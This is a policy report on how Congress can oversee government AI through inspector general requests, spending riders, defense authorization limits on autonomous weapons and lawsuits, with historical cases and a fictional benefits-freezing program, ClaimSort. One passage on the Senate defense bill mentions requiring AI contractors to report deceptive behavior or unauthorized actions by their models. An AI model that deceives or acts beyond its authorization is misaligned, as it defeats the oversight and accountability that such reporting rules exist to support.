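A request to an inspector general (IG) is more useful if it asks something that auditors can test from inside the department. For example, auditors can use ClaimSort's access logs to investigate whether the vendor can copy claimants' medical records and whether the department would know if it did. If the request asks only whether ClaimSort is lawful, the IG may leave the matter to the department's lawyers.

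The request should also cover timing and secrecy. An agency can extend a pilot across the country in two years, so a member can ask the IG to issue an early alert if the auditors find something urgent. Before the work starts, the member can also ask the IG to commit to publishing one or two results, such as how often caseworkers reverse a freeze, even if the rest stays secret.

The department's management decision is due 90 days after the report is issued, or by whatever deadline the department sets. If it has not arrived by then, the member can ask the IG to confirm this in writing. Cuffari's March 4 memo gave that confirmation for the checkpoint audit, so Congress had a dated document to compare with the secretary's sworn testimony.

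## Appropriations riders

An inspector general can report that an agency bought phone location data in breach of its own rules, but the agency may keep buying it. Congress can end the purchases with a rider that bars the agency from spending money on them. Of the six instruments, only a rider and a court order can force an agency to stop using a system.

### Why a rider binds

The Constitution prohibits spending Treasury money without an appropriation made by law. The Antideficiency Act prohibits individual officials from spending or committing more than Congress has made available. If a spending law provides no money for ClaimSort, the fictional program that freezes disability payments, the amount available for it is zero, and an official who pays the vendor's next invoice violates the Act. The official can face suspension or dismissal, and the head of the department must report the violation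 to the president and Congress. A knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, although no one is known to have been prosecuted.

Pasachoff and colleagues describe how GAO applied this reasoning in its June 2026 ruling on the disinformation board at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and found that DHS had violated both a spending law and the Antideficiency Act. DHS had set up the board in 2022 and closed it within months, so the ruling came about four years too late to stop the board's work.

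A rider's practical effect depends on the lawyers and payment officers inside the agency. *GAO's role in appropriations oversight* (Pasachoff, Schulman and Superable, 2025) explains that officials who approve an illegal payment may have to repay it themselves, and can protect themselves by asking GAO for a decision first. Agencies requested 52 of the 126 decisions in the paper's data, which cover executive branch conduct from January 2013 to January 2025. An official who worries about repayment may stop an invoice before any overseer learns of it.

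Courts seldom rule on these questions because finding someone the spending has injured is often hard. People may have a case when a barred program acts directly on them. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court let criminal defendants enforce a rider that kept the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. A claimant whose payment ClaimSort froze despite a rider could try a similar argument.

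### Bans, conditions and reports

Most riders begin with the words "None of the funds". The formula comes from the rules of the House and Senate, which generally keep new law out of spending bills. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (2016), a proper limitation restricts money without changing existing law. For ClaimSort, a member could choose among these forms:

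- **An outright ban.** "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to operate ClaimSort, or any other system that scores claims in order to freeze payment."
- **A ban until a condition is met.** The same sentence, followed by "until the Government Accountability Office reports that it has tested a sample of frozen claims and that fewer than 2 percent were valid."
- **A reporting duty.** "The secretary shall report each month the number of payments that ClaimSort froze and the number that staff released."

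A ban is the easiest of the three to enforce but the hardest to pass. A condition can attract members who like a program but doubt that it is ready. A reporting duty burdens the agency least, but by itself it doesn't stop the program. Because a reporting duty is technically new law and not a limit on money, a member could object to it under the rule against legislating in appropriations bills, though *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making* (MacDonald 2013) notes that majorities in both chambers routinely ignore that rule.

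When committees write limits into the report accompanying a bill rather than into the bill itself, the Congressional Research Service warns that those limits do not legally bind the agency. In the House, a limit may apply only to money in the same bill and only for that fiscal year, unless the chamber waives the rule. The Senate has no such restriction.

### How long riders last

A rider normally expires when the fiscal year ends on September 30, so Congress has to enact it again each year. The stopgap laws that fund agencies when a budget is late usually carry existing riders forward. If Congress neither renews a rider nor carries it forward, the agency can resume the restricted activity on October 1.

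*Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions* (MacDonald 2010) is the main study of how Congress uses this tool. It examined every rider affecting policy in bills that the House Appropriations Committee reported from 1993 to 2002, and every rider that forbade regulatory action from 1989 to 2009. MacDonald found that Congress used more riders when its majority disagreed with the president, and that riders dealt with prominent policy questions as well as minor ones. Riders are also harder to veto than other legislation, because a president who rejects one must reject the whole spending bill.

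The 2013 study followed 105 riders against regulations from year to year. They lasted 4.9 years on average, but the median was two years because a few survived for decades. One that blocked a health eligibility rule for Native Americans was still in force in 2009, after 21 years. When a rider was enacted under divided government and one party then took control of both branches, Congress became 40 to 72 percent more likely to drop it, depending on the model. Evidence that riders survive while government stays divided was weaker, and reached only the loosest level of statistical significance in two of four models.

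These findings apply only partly to AI. MacDonald counted the riders Congress wrote but did not check whether agencies obeyed them. That hardly matters for regulations, since an agency can't issue one in secret, but it can keep running software without anyone outside seeing it.

MacDonald also shows that a rider can work without becoming law. In 2001 the House voted to block the Transportation Department from processing applications by Mexican trucking companies. President Bush threatened a veto, and the two sides settled on $140 million for inspection stations and a set of safety standards. Six years later Congress enacted a rider against a pilot program for the trucks. The department kept the pilot running for more than a year, arguing that Congress had banned money to "establish" a program and this one already existed. Congress had to write a second, broader ban in 2009. Any rider against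 an AI system already in use should therefore cover starting, operating, continuing and expanding it.

### Total Information Awareness

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began Total Information Awareness after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The program funded research on software that could search many databases at once for signs of terrorist planning. Much of that software would not count as AI today, but agencies now buy AI for the same purpose. Total Information Awareness is the clearest example of Congress using a rider to end a program.

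Congress started with a mild restriction on the Total Information Awareness program. In February 2003 it gave the administration 90 days to explain the program or lose its research money, and it barred agencies from using the system on Americans unless a law specifically authorized it. The Pentagon delivered the report in May and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. Ron Wyden, the Democratic senator behind the February limit, then proposed cutting off its funding entirely.

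The Senate's bill stopped spending on Total Information Awareness, while the House's bill let research continue but barred agencies from deploying the system or transferring it to one another, according to the text in beSpacific's *Limitations on Total Information Awareness Program Deployment*. The Bush administration opposed the Senate version, and Pentagon officials lobbied to save the program, according to Nextgov's *DARPA seeks funding* (2003). That summer a DARPA project for betting on future terrorist attacks also became public, which Wyden said gave him another reason to continue his efforts.

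The negotiators adopted the Senate's version. The final clause, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), covers money in "this or any other Act", so the Pentagon could not pay for the program from another account. It defines the program by both of its names and includes its individual components and "any successor program", in any federal department. The negotiators also told the Pentagon to close DARPA's Information Awareness Office immediately and listed four research projects that could continue, including automatic translation and the detection of disease outbreaks.

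But the same clause allowed money for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, as described in a classified annex to the bill. Agencies could deploy those tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. Fox News reported in *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed* that Senate aides' comments at the time indicated that some of the program's software was moving to other agencies. Press reports in 2006 traced two of the program's projects to a research office housed at the National Security Agency, where they had new code names.

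The rider changed practice by ending DARPA's program and closing the office that ran it. The plan for a single system to search Americans' records did not return under its old name, but Congress allowed some of the tools to continue under a classified budget.

### CAPPS II and Secure Flight

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was meanwhile building CAPPS II, a system for deciding which airline passengers needed extra screening. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) describes the planned process. Passengers would give their name, address, phone number and date of birth when booking. Commercial data companies would check these details and return a score for how likely the details were to be genuine. TSA would then search government databases, including intelligence files, and rate each passenger as an acceptable, unknown or unacceptable risk. Passengers rated unacceptable would get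 no boarding pass and would be met by police. TSA expected to send 1 to 3 percent of passengers for extra checks, down from about 15 percent under the older, airline-run system.

Congress did not ban CAPPS II. In the homeland security spending law for fiscal 2004, it allowed testing but barred TSA from spending money to deploy the system until GAO had reported that eight conditions were met. TSA also couldn't use data from the tests to screen anyone or keep anyone off a flight. The law, reproduced in the ACLU's *Legislation mandating GAO report on CAPPS II* (2004), required that:

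- passengers could appeal a decision and correct wrong information;
- errors in the databases would not lead to a large number of mistaken matches;
- TSA had stress-tested the search tools and shown that they were accurate;
- the department had an internal oversight board for the system;
- operational safeguards reduced the opportunities for abuse;
- the system had substantial protection against hackers;
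- TSA had adopted policies for overseeing how staff used it;
- the system's design raised no specific privacy concerns.

President Bush signed the law but objected to this clause. In his *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2004* (Bush, 2003), he said the executive branch would treat it "as advisory", because he read a 1983 Supreme Court decision as barring Congress from giving GAO, its own agent, a veto over how the executive carries out the law. TSA could have cited that statement and deployed CAPPS II anyway, but it never did.

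GAO found in February 2004 that TSA had met one of the rider's conditions, the creation of an oversight board. TSA had not finished its early tests because airlines had been slow to hand over passenger data over privacy concerns. DHS cancelled the system that August. GAO says its work contributed to the decision, but the rider was not the only cause. A month earlier, the 9/11 Commission had recommended that the government take over checking passengers against terrorist watch lists, and DHS needed a program that did so.

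Secure Flight, which replaced CAPPS II, was narrower. TSA would compare passengers' details with the watch lists and add commercial data only if tests showed a benefit. Congress applied the earlier conditions to Secure Flight and added two, one on the needs of states with unusual air travel and one on cost estimates. Congress kept renewing the restriction, including in the fiscal 2006 law, which prompted a review that GAO described to a Senate committee. Eventually the secretary of homeland security had to certify that the conditions were met, and GAO checked the certification.

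| When | Who judged | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | GAO, on CAPPS II | 1 of 8 |
| March 2005 | GAO, on Secure Flight | 1 of 10, with work under way on the rest |
| September 2008 | DHS, on its own program | 10 of 10 |
| Early January 2009 | GAO | 5 of 10 still not met |
| Late January 2009 | GAO | 6 met, 3 partly met, 1 not met |
| April 2009 | GAO | 9 met, 1 partly met |
| April 2010 | GAO | 10 of 10 |

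The figures come from GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005), GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) and a final letter, GAO (2010). DHS certified in September 2008 that it had met the conditions, but less than four months later GAO found half of them unmet. If Congress had relied on the secretary's certification alone, DHS could have launched the system with those conditions unmet.

TSA also moved quickly once it needed a favorable GAO finding to put its system into use. In January 2009 it had not met five of the ten conditions, and by April it had met nine and partly met the last. By contrast, after GAO's 2023 audit of civilian agencies' AI, eight agencies missed their own deadlines, and no money depended on meeting them. The comparison is rough, because TSA had years to prepare and badly wanted the program, but the funding condition gave it a reason to finish.

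The condition was looser than it looked. In late January 2009, with four conditions still not fully met, GAO concluded that TSA had done enough to begin initial operations, and Secure Flight started that year. In *GAO moves the goalposts to “approve” Secure Flight*, privacy campaigners at Papers, Please! accused GAO of redefining the conditions so that TSA could pass. They had a point, because GAO counted a condition as met when TSA had completed the key activities that federal guidance and good practice called for, which didn't show that passengers receive due process or that mistakes are rare. But Congress had left GAO to decide what "a large number" of mistakes meant, when a number in the law would have helped both sides. It had also demanded that there be no privacy concerns at all, which no system that handles passengers' names and birth dates could satisfy.

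GAO also noted in 2009 that TSA had no plan for regularly checking how well its name matching worked. In *Secure Flight* (2014), GAO still called on TSA to do more to establish whether the program was effective. By then the rider no longer applied, and TSA was again sorting passengers into high, low and unknown risk. It used watch lists, other government criteria and its PreCheck program, not the commercial identity scores planned for CAPPS II.

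### The National Applications Office

In 2007 DHS announced an office that would give police and homeland security agencies access to images from US spy satellites. Since the 1960s, agencies had obtained classified imagery for mapping and disaster relief through a committee led by the Interior Department. The new office would take requests from many more users. The plan was not an AI system, but Congress stopped it with the same kind of funding condition it had used for passenger screening.

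The spending law for fiscal 2008 barred DHS from using money to "commence operations" of the National Applications Office until the secretary certified that the office complied with all existing laws, including privacy and civil liberties standards, and GAO had reviewed the certification. The secretary certified the office's compliance in April 2008. In November, GAO's *National Applications Office Certification Review* (2008) concluded that DHS had not fully justified the certification. For example, the office planned to refuse law enforcement requests until officials had settled the legal questions, but it had not clearly distinguished those requests from homeland security ones. DHS replied that its definitions were clear enough.

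The review had some effect before GAO published it. DHS's original privacy assessment did not identify the risks, but the department wrote a much better one in July after auditors raised the problem.

However, Congress required GAO only to review the certification, not to agree with it, so DHS could have argued that a critical review satisfied the law. A later spending law let the office begin a "stringently limited version" of the program, according to a press account summarized in the Benton Institute's *New surveillance program will turn military satellites on US*. The Congressional Research Service's *Satellite Surveillance* confirms that Congress included similar restrictions in a stopgap law.

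The delay lasted until a new administration took office. According to SpaceNews, Representative Jane Harman introduced a bill on June 4, 2009, to close the office and another, with Representative Norm Dicks, to cut off its funding, which she said DHS had requested in a classified annex. Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano ended the program on June 23. CBS News' *Napolitano Kills U.S. Satellite Program* says she decided after a five-month review in which local officials helped persuade DHS to prioritize other ways of sharing information.

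If the review did take five months, it began before Harman's bills, so they can't have prompted it. DHS had wanted to open the office under a secretary who supported it, but the rider helped keep it from operating fully until a secretary who did not support it took over. That delay mattered because a program that has barely started is far easier to cancel than one that police departments already depend on.

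### The House votes on warrantless searches

All three of those riders became law. A rider on searches of Americans' communications never did, although the House voted for it twice by wide margins.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. This includes messages Americans exchange with those foreigners, and intelligence agencies can search the collection for an American's name or email address. In June 2014 Representatives Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, offered an amendment to the defense spending bill to bar money for such searches without a warrant. It would also have barred the National Security Agency and the CIA from asking companies to build weaknesses into their products. The House adopted the amendment by 293 votes to 123,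 but congressional leaders left it out of the spending law passed that December.

In June 2015 the House adopted a similar amendment by 255 to 174, and the leaders left it out again. A third attempt failed in the House by 198 to 222 in June 2016, days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida.

Massie and Lofgren's effort to limit Section 702 failed where the one against Total Information Awareness succeeded because the limit had less support at the last stage. In 2003 the Senate had the strict version in its own bill, so its negotiators had a provision to defend. Massie and Lofgren had a floor majority in one chamber, but the leaders and intelligence committee members who shaped the final deal mostly opposed them. Section 702 was also a working program that intelligence officials defended as essential, while Total Information Awareness was still research. Party control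 can't explain the difference, since Republicans held both chambers and the White House in 2003 and Congress still restricted two of the administration's security programs.

A member planning a rider should therefore look for a senator on the Appropriations Committee before counting votes on the House floor.

### Money that a rider does not reach

An agency that loses money for one program may do the same work under another name. Congress can best guard against this by defining what it is defunding by function, as the successor and component language did in 2003. That language doesn't prevent Congress itself from making exceptions in a classified annex.

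Money from outside the annual bills is now a bigger problem for riders. The budget law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025 gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) about $75 billion, on top of a regular budget of about $10 billion a year. Customs and Border Protection received about $6.2 billion for border technology, and the law lists AI among the permitted uses. Both sums remain available until September 30, 2029. A rider that limits "funds made available by this Act" does not apply to this money, so ICE could use its share to pay for a system the rider bars. The section on choosing instruments covers the 2026 lapse in homeland security funding, which tested ICE's independence from the annual bills.

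A rider with the phrase "this or any other Act" would apply to the 2025 money. The phrase extends the rider to more accounts but not to more years, so Congress would still have to renew the clause. House rules also forbid such a clause unless the House agrees to a waiver, which the majority's leaders control.

WISeR, Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot, belongs to the Medicare agency's Innovation Center, which has a standing appropriation of $10 billion every ten years. A ban on WISeR that covered only money from the annual appropriations bill might therefore leave the center free to keep paying for much of the pilot.

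### When the president contests Congress's control of spending

Riders depend on officials not spending money Congress has withheld. Most spending disputes with the second Trump administration instead concern its refusal to spend money Congress provided. An administration that likes to withhold money can easily obey a ban on funding a program it doesn't care about. The danger to riders comes from its claims that it can spend without Congress's permission, such as to pay troops and airport screeners during shutdowns. Pasachoff, Schulman and Superable quote senior officials who, at the end of Trump's first term, described a plan to defend a presidential right to choose when and how to spend public money.

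Several checks that make officials cautious have weakened at once. Agencies made almost half of all requests for GAO's spending decisions under George W. Bush and 30 percent in Trump's first term. By July 2026 they had made none in his second, according to Pasachoff and colleagues. Some may be asking for informal advice, which GAO doesn't publish. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel treats GAO's decisions as advisory. The administration also took down the website where the law requires it to post its decisions on releasing money to agencies. Outsiders could use those postings to see whether funds were moving toward a barred purpose. A court later ordered the site restored. Even the Republican chair of the House Appropriations Committee suggested early in Trump's second term that spending laws were not real laws.

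The Antideficiency Act is still in force. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so an official who knowingly pays for a barred system this year could be prosecuted under another president. GAO's 2026 ruling on a board that DHS closed in 2022 shows that such questions can outlast an administration. But deterrence now depends more on individual officials' caution and on lawsuits, and less on agencies' habit of asking before they spend.

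### Riders on AI in 2026

No enacted rider appears to ban or condition a named use of AI by a civilian agency. Readers can check this with MacDonald's method of searching each spending law for "no" and "none" and reading every clause that turns up. The next section covers the fiscal 2027 provisions on military AI.

The nearest civilian candidate is the ban on WISeR spending that the House Appropriations Committee adopted in June 2026. It has not advanced as far as the surveillance amendments of 2014 and 2015, which passed the full House before leaders dropped them. Opponents of the pilot should watch whether the ban appears in the final law or only in the accompanying report, and whether its wording covers the Innovation Center's own money.

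## Limits on military AI in the defense authorization act

Members of Congress who want a rule on military AI to last longer than a spending-bill rider usually put it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. The NDAA authorizes programs and attaches rules to them, while a separate spending law provides the money. Members can expect an NDAA every year, since the Senate Armed Services Committee counts the fiscal 2027 bill as the 66th in an unbroken annual series. The House rule against writing new law into spending bills doesn't apply to the NDAA, so a provision can go straight into the permanent U.S. Code.

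The committee's fiscal 2027 bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), contains both temporary and permanent rules. One clause would bar the Pentagon from using that year's money to cut the number of deployed long-range nuclear missiles below the legal minimum. Another would add a section on autonomous weapons to Title 10, the part of the code that governs the military, where it would stay until Congress repealed it.

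Permanent NDAA rules can be harder to enforce than spending riders. An official who ignores an NDAA rule with no spending limit attached does not violate the Antideficiency Act, and so does not face the threat of dismissal or prosecution that makes riders work. The Pentagon generally follows the text anyway, though sometimes slowly, because the armed services committees write the next year's act and the Senate committee also reviews senior officers' promotions. For example, the Senate bill would hold back 15 percent of the travel money of the Air Force secretary's office until the secretary delivers a missile strategy that last year's act required.

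### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need.

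The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Its key phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An officer who watches a screen and can cancel each shot exercises judgment, but an officer who launches a drone toward a battlefield an hour away and loses contact with it arguably does too.

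Earlier NDAAs left the directive in place and asked for information about it. The fiscal 2024 act requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing it. The fiscal 2025 act added a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also stated a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. These provisions can produce disclosure but don't prohibit any weapon.

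### Two memos in 2026

In January 2026 a Pentagon memo required contracts with AI suppliers to include "any lawful use" terms, which prevent a company from forbidding uses that the law allows. The section on national security lawsuits covers the resulting dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The requirement also made Congress's decisions more important, because if suppliers can't set limits, the only ones left are in law and the Pentagon's own policy.

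In a June 5 memorandum, the president ordered the department to rewrite Directive 3000.09. A directive is an internal order, so the executive branch can change it without a vote in Congress. Because of the 30-day notice rule, a member of the defense committees can ask for the notice to find out whether a new version is in force.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on June 2. On June 8, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Armed Services Committee and the defense appropriations subcommittee, introduced another. Two days later the Armed Services Committee finished its NDAA. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows the Reed-Coons bill into the base version of the NDAA. The committee also adopted an amendment from Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, to ensure "ultimate human responsibility," according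 to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). The phrase comes from Kelly's own Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). The committee approved the whole NDAA by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

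This was an unusual success for the minority party. Democrats got it partly because the NDAA needs votes from both parties in the Senate, and partly because the text does not oppose autonomous weapons. The text begins by setting a Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight.

### The Senate text, applied to one drone

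If the Army wanted a drone that finds and attacks armored vehicles without an operator's approval, Section 1647 of the Senate bill would apply at each stage.

Before the Army built a prototype, the undersecretary for research and engineering, or someone else the secretary chose, would have to verify the design. The drone would have to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it couldn't, it would have to stop or ask for new instructions. Pentagon lawyers would have to complete a preliminary legal review.

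The Army would then have to test the drone in realistic conditions, including enemy interference. The director of operational test and evaluation, who runs the Pentagon's independent testing office, would oversee the tests and could order new ones after software changes. The drone would need a second review, with an updated legal opinion, before any unit received it. Both approvals would lapse after three years.

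In combat, operators would need ways to supervise the drone and end an attack. The drone would also need a fail-safe that gives them manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. The Pentagon would keep records of the target data, the system's decision logic and the operators' actions, in enough detail to review the attack later. Operators would train to identify targets without the system in case it failed. They could also report doubts about the system without fear of reprisal.

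The bill would create a central repository of incidents, modeled on aviation safety reporting. Units would have to report wrong target selections even when the weapon never fires, as when a drone selects an ambulance and its operator calls off the attack. Near misses are worth reporting because they are more common than disasters and reveal the same faults.

The section also forbids the use of AI or autonomy for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought that ban in 2023. Unlike Gillibrand's bill, the section doesn't ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. Under the committee's text, AI could still recommend what to strike as long as a person decided whether to launch.

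Section 1653 would require the secretary to issue regulations within 180 days to ensure that investigators can identify the people responsible for any use of force by an AI-enabled weapon. Exercises would have to test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it. The regulations would have to follow Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so much of their content would depend on the rewrite that the president ordered. The phrase about appropriate human judgment would remain, because the bill repeats it.

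Other clauses would help overseers learn what the Pentagon is buying. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that one would require "other transaction" agreements, such as the Pentagon's 2025 deals with four AI companies, to be reported publicly in the same way as ordinary contracts. Large AI contractors would also have to report deceptive behavior or unauthorized actions by their models, and every AI supplier would have to provide a detailed list of the models, data and hardware behind its product.

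### What the qualifiers allow

| What the Senate text requires | What loosens it |
|---|---|
| Operators can supervise a weapon and stop an attack | Applies "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable |
| Two reviews before troops get the weapon | A "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon counts as verified |
| Full testing for higher-risk weapons | The department decides which weapons are higher-risk |
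| Records of target selection | Applies as far as practicable |
| No lethal force without human judgment | "Appropriate levels" of judgment are enough |
| All the rules in section 1647 | They don't prevent rapid deployment in a crisis, conflict or war |

The defense authorization bill appears to finally define "appropriate levels of human judgment", using two levels based on how much harm a weapon could do if it failed. The armored-vehicle drone would be Level 2 because a failure could kill people. The level indicates how thoroughly the Army should test the drone, but not whether a soldier has to look at each target.

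The requirement that people be able to stop a weapon is also unclear. One clause requires, without exception, a way for people to shut down a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. A later clause requires a way to end an attack only when the system's design makes that appropriate. The Pentagon could argue that a drone designed to fly without a radio link satisfies the second clause, and critics could reply that it violates the first. Negotiators could remove the conflict by deleting one phrase.

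The crisis clause is the broadest exception. Under it, nothing in the section prevents the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-based military capabilities in a national security crisis, conflict or war. If the bill had been law in July 2026, the clause could have applied immediately, because the United States was at war with Iran. The clause is also harder to oversee than a waiver, because it requires neither a signature nor a notice. An official has to sign a waiver, which gives Congress a name and a date to ask about. The bill also describes the whole section as temporary until the technology matures, but it doesn't assign anyone to decide when that has happened.

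Several categories are fully exempt, including mines, unarmed platforms and cyber tools that officials reasonably judge to be non-lethal. Supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they strike objects rather than people. That exemption makes sense for a ship facing a wave of missiles, because an operator could not approve each shot quickly enough.

### Surveillance inside the United States

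The Senate text would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, though on a close reading the ban covers much less than this summary suggests. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) presents it as one of the bill's main bans.

The ban exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law". The Pentagon could argue that no law clearly forbids using AI to analyze purchased data, much as immigration agencies defended buying phone location data. The drafters seem to have meant to cover purchased data, since the ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", but the exemption undoes much of that coverage.

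The section also ends by limiting its scope to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, so the ban would not cover an AI system that built profiles of protesters from their social media posts. The drafters may have meant the ban to reach further, because the same section requires privacy assessments for AI that uses Privacy Act records, an odd requirement for a section mainly about weapons. But a Pentagon lawyer would point to the limit on scope. The Arms Control Association also found the text less specific on domestic surveillance than rival proposals from Democratic senators. To make the ban effective, Congress could move it into its own section and list the practices it forbids, such as searching purchased location data for a person in the United States without a warrant.

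### The House text

The House bill does much less to limit weapons. As Field summarizes it, before the House vote, the bill would:

- set up a department-wide program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities;
- let the Pentagon ban certain AI platforms and remove them from its systems;
- order a framework for deploying AI quickly on the department's shared platforms;
- direct the department to review its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that helps with targeting or planning.

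The last item leaves the Pentagon to review its own rules, and the president has already ordered it to rewrite the main one. The two chambers do agree on incident reporting, so that provision has the best chance of surviving negotiations.

On July 17, House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced a separate bill with further limits, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). It would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, except in missile defense. For five years, commanders would also have to confirm AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. The confirmation rule is more specific than anything in the Senate text, and an auditor could check compliance by asking which source confirmed each target.

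### Where the bills stand

The House passed its NDAA on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, nearly along party lines. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats opposed it because of the Iran war. Senate Democrats had already blocked the committee's bill for the same reason. The July 14 vote to take it up was 50 to 46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026), short of the 60 votes needed. Many of the senators who wanted limits on military AI were therefore blocking the bill that contained them.

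*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compares the two versions and shows that the Senate's was still only a committee text in mid-October, two weeks after the new fiscal year began. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging members to include limits.

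The NDAA is normally late, and last year's became law in December. When the Senate has not passed its own version, leaders of the two armed services committees usually negotiate a final text that both chambers pass with few changes. A provision in only one version can be dropped at that stage without a recorded vote, as the House's limits on warrantless searches were in 2014 and 2015. The House had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill to its NDAA, and President Trump had said he would sign nothing else until that bill reached him.

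Sections 1647 and 1653 don't bind anyone until a final act is signed. If the act becomes law, the first things to check are whether the final text keeps the crisis clause and the limit on scope.

The defense spending bill offers a second chance to limit military AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is a draft dated November 15 that the committee prepared for its own vote. The committee's accompanying *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion. Its opening criticizes how slowly the Pentagon buys innovative technology, and it proposes adding about $92 billion to the president's request for priorities that include drones. Those priorities favor buying autonomous weapons faster. A binding rule on how to use them would need a rider in the bill itself. Coons is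 well placed to seek one because he helped write the NDAA text and is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that drafts defense spending. A sentence barring money for AI that decides on nuclear launch would make such spending a violation of the Antideficiency Act for at least a year.

### Who would check compliance

The Pentagon would do most of the checking. The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon, but the Senate text would make one undersecretary or a designee responsible, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The testing office is more independent, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. After such a cut, the office would struggle to test every new weapon against realistic opponents.

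Congress would get a yearly report until 2037. The incident repository would stay inside the department, and the bill gives Congress no explicit right to see individual entries. The public would see even less, because the Defense Department doesn't have to publish an AI use case inventory. Lawsuits are unlikely to make up for this limited oversight, since few people could show a court that a missing test or record had harmed them.

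The bill gives GAO no role in checking the AI rules, although it orders the agency to review the Pentagon's flu vaccine requirements. It also orders an independent assessment of troop changes in Europe and requires the secretary to give GAO timely access to the data and models behind those changes. Negotiators could copy that access clause into Section 1647 and ask GAO to examine a sample of weapon reviews and incident reports each year. The committee could also hold back travel money until the first AI report arrives, as it would for the Air Force's missile strategy.

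### The case for flexibility

The Pentagon has good reasons to resist rigid rules. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, so a law requiring constant human control would give the enemy an easy way to disable the drone. Missile defenses may have only seconds to respond. A definition Congress writes in 2026 may be a poor fit for the weapons of 2030, and a directive is much easier to update than a statute. Commanders are already responsible under the law of war for the attacks they order, whatever weapon they use.

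These arguments are strongest against requirements that apply during an attack, most of which the Senate text already relaxes, and much weaker against the rest. Saving target data doesn't slow a drone in combat, though the records may be lost if the drone is. Near misses are reported after the battle. Testing does delay deployment, but commanders also lose time and trust when a weapon attacks the wrong vehicle.

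Rules that are easy to update have a drawback as well as an advantage, because an official who finds a safeguard inconvenient may be able to remove it. Congress could leave the degree of human control flexible but set strict rules for records, incident reports and outside audits, with no exception for crises. Investigators could then establish what a weapon did and who ordered its use, even if the Pentagon and its critics still disagreed about how much human judgment was appropriate.

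## Lawsuits against government data systems and automated decisions

Few people can sue over the government's failure to test a weapon. A voter can sue more easily if she loses her registration because a federal database lists her as a noncitizen, and so can a historian whose grant ends after a chatbot flags it. Plaintiffs in both situations won in 2026, but the Supreme Court has since suspended the database ruling, and the judge in the grants case did not order immediate payment.

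Many of the systems in these cases match records or apply fixed formulas, so they are not AI in the strict sense. The cases are still relevant because someone suing over an AI system faces the same legal obstacles, and agencies' AI tools often run on the same linked records.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff first needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the agency caused and a court could remedy. An error in a file may not be enough. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court let about 1,800 people sue a credit reporting company that had told businesses they might be terrorists or other serious criminals. It held that roughly 6,000 others lacked standing because the company had never sent their misleading reports to anyone. By that reasoning, a person whose payment was frozen by the fictional ClaimSort program could sue, but a person it only scored might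 not be able to. An organization can sue for its members if at least one of them has standing.

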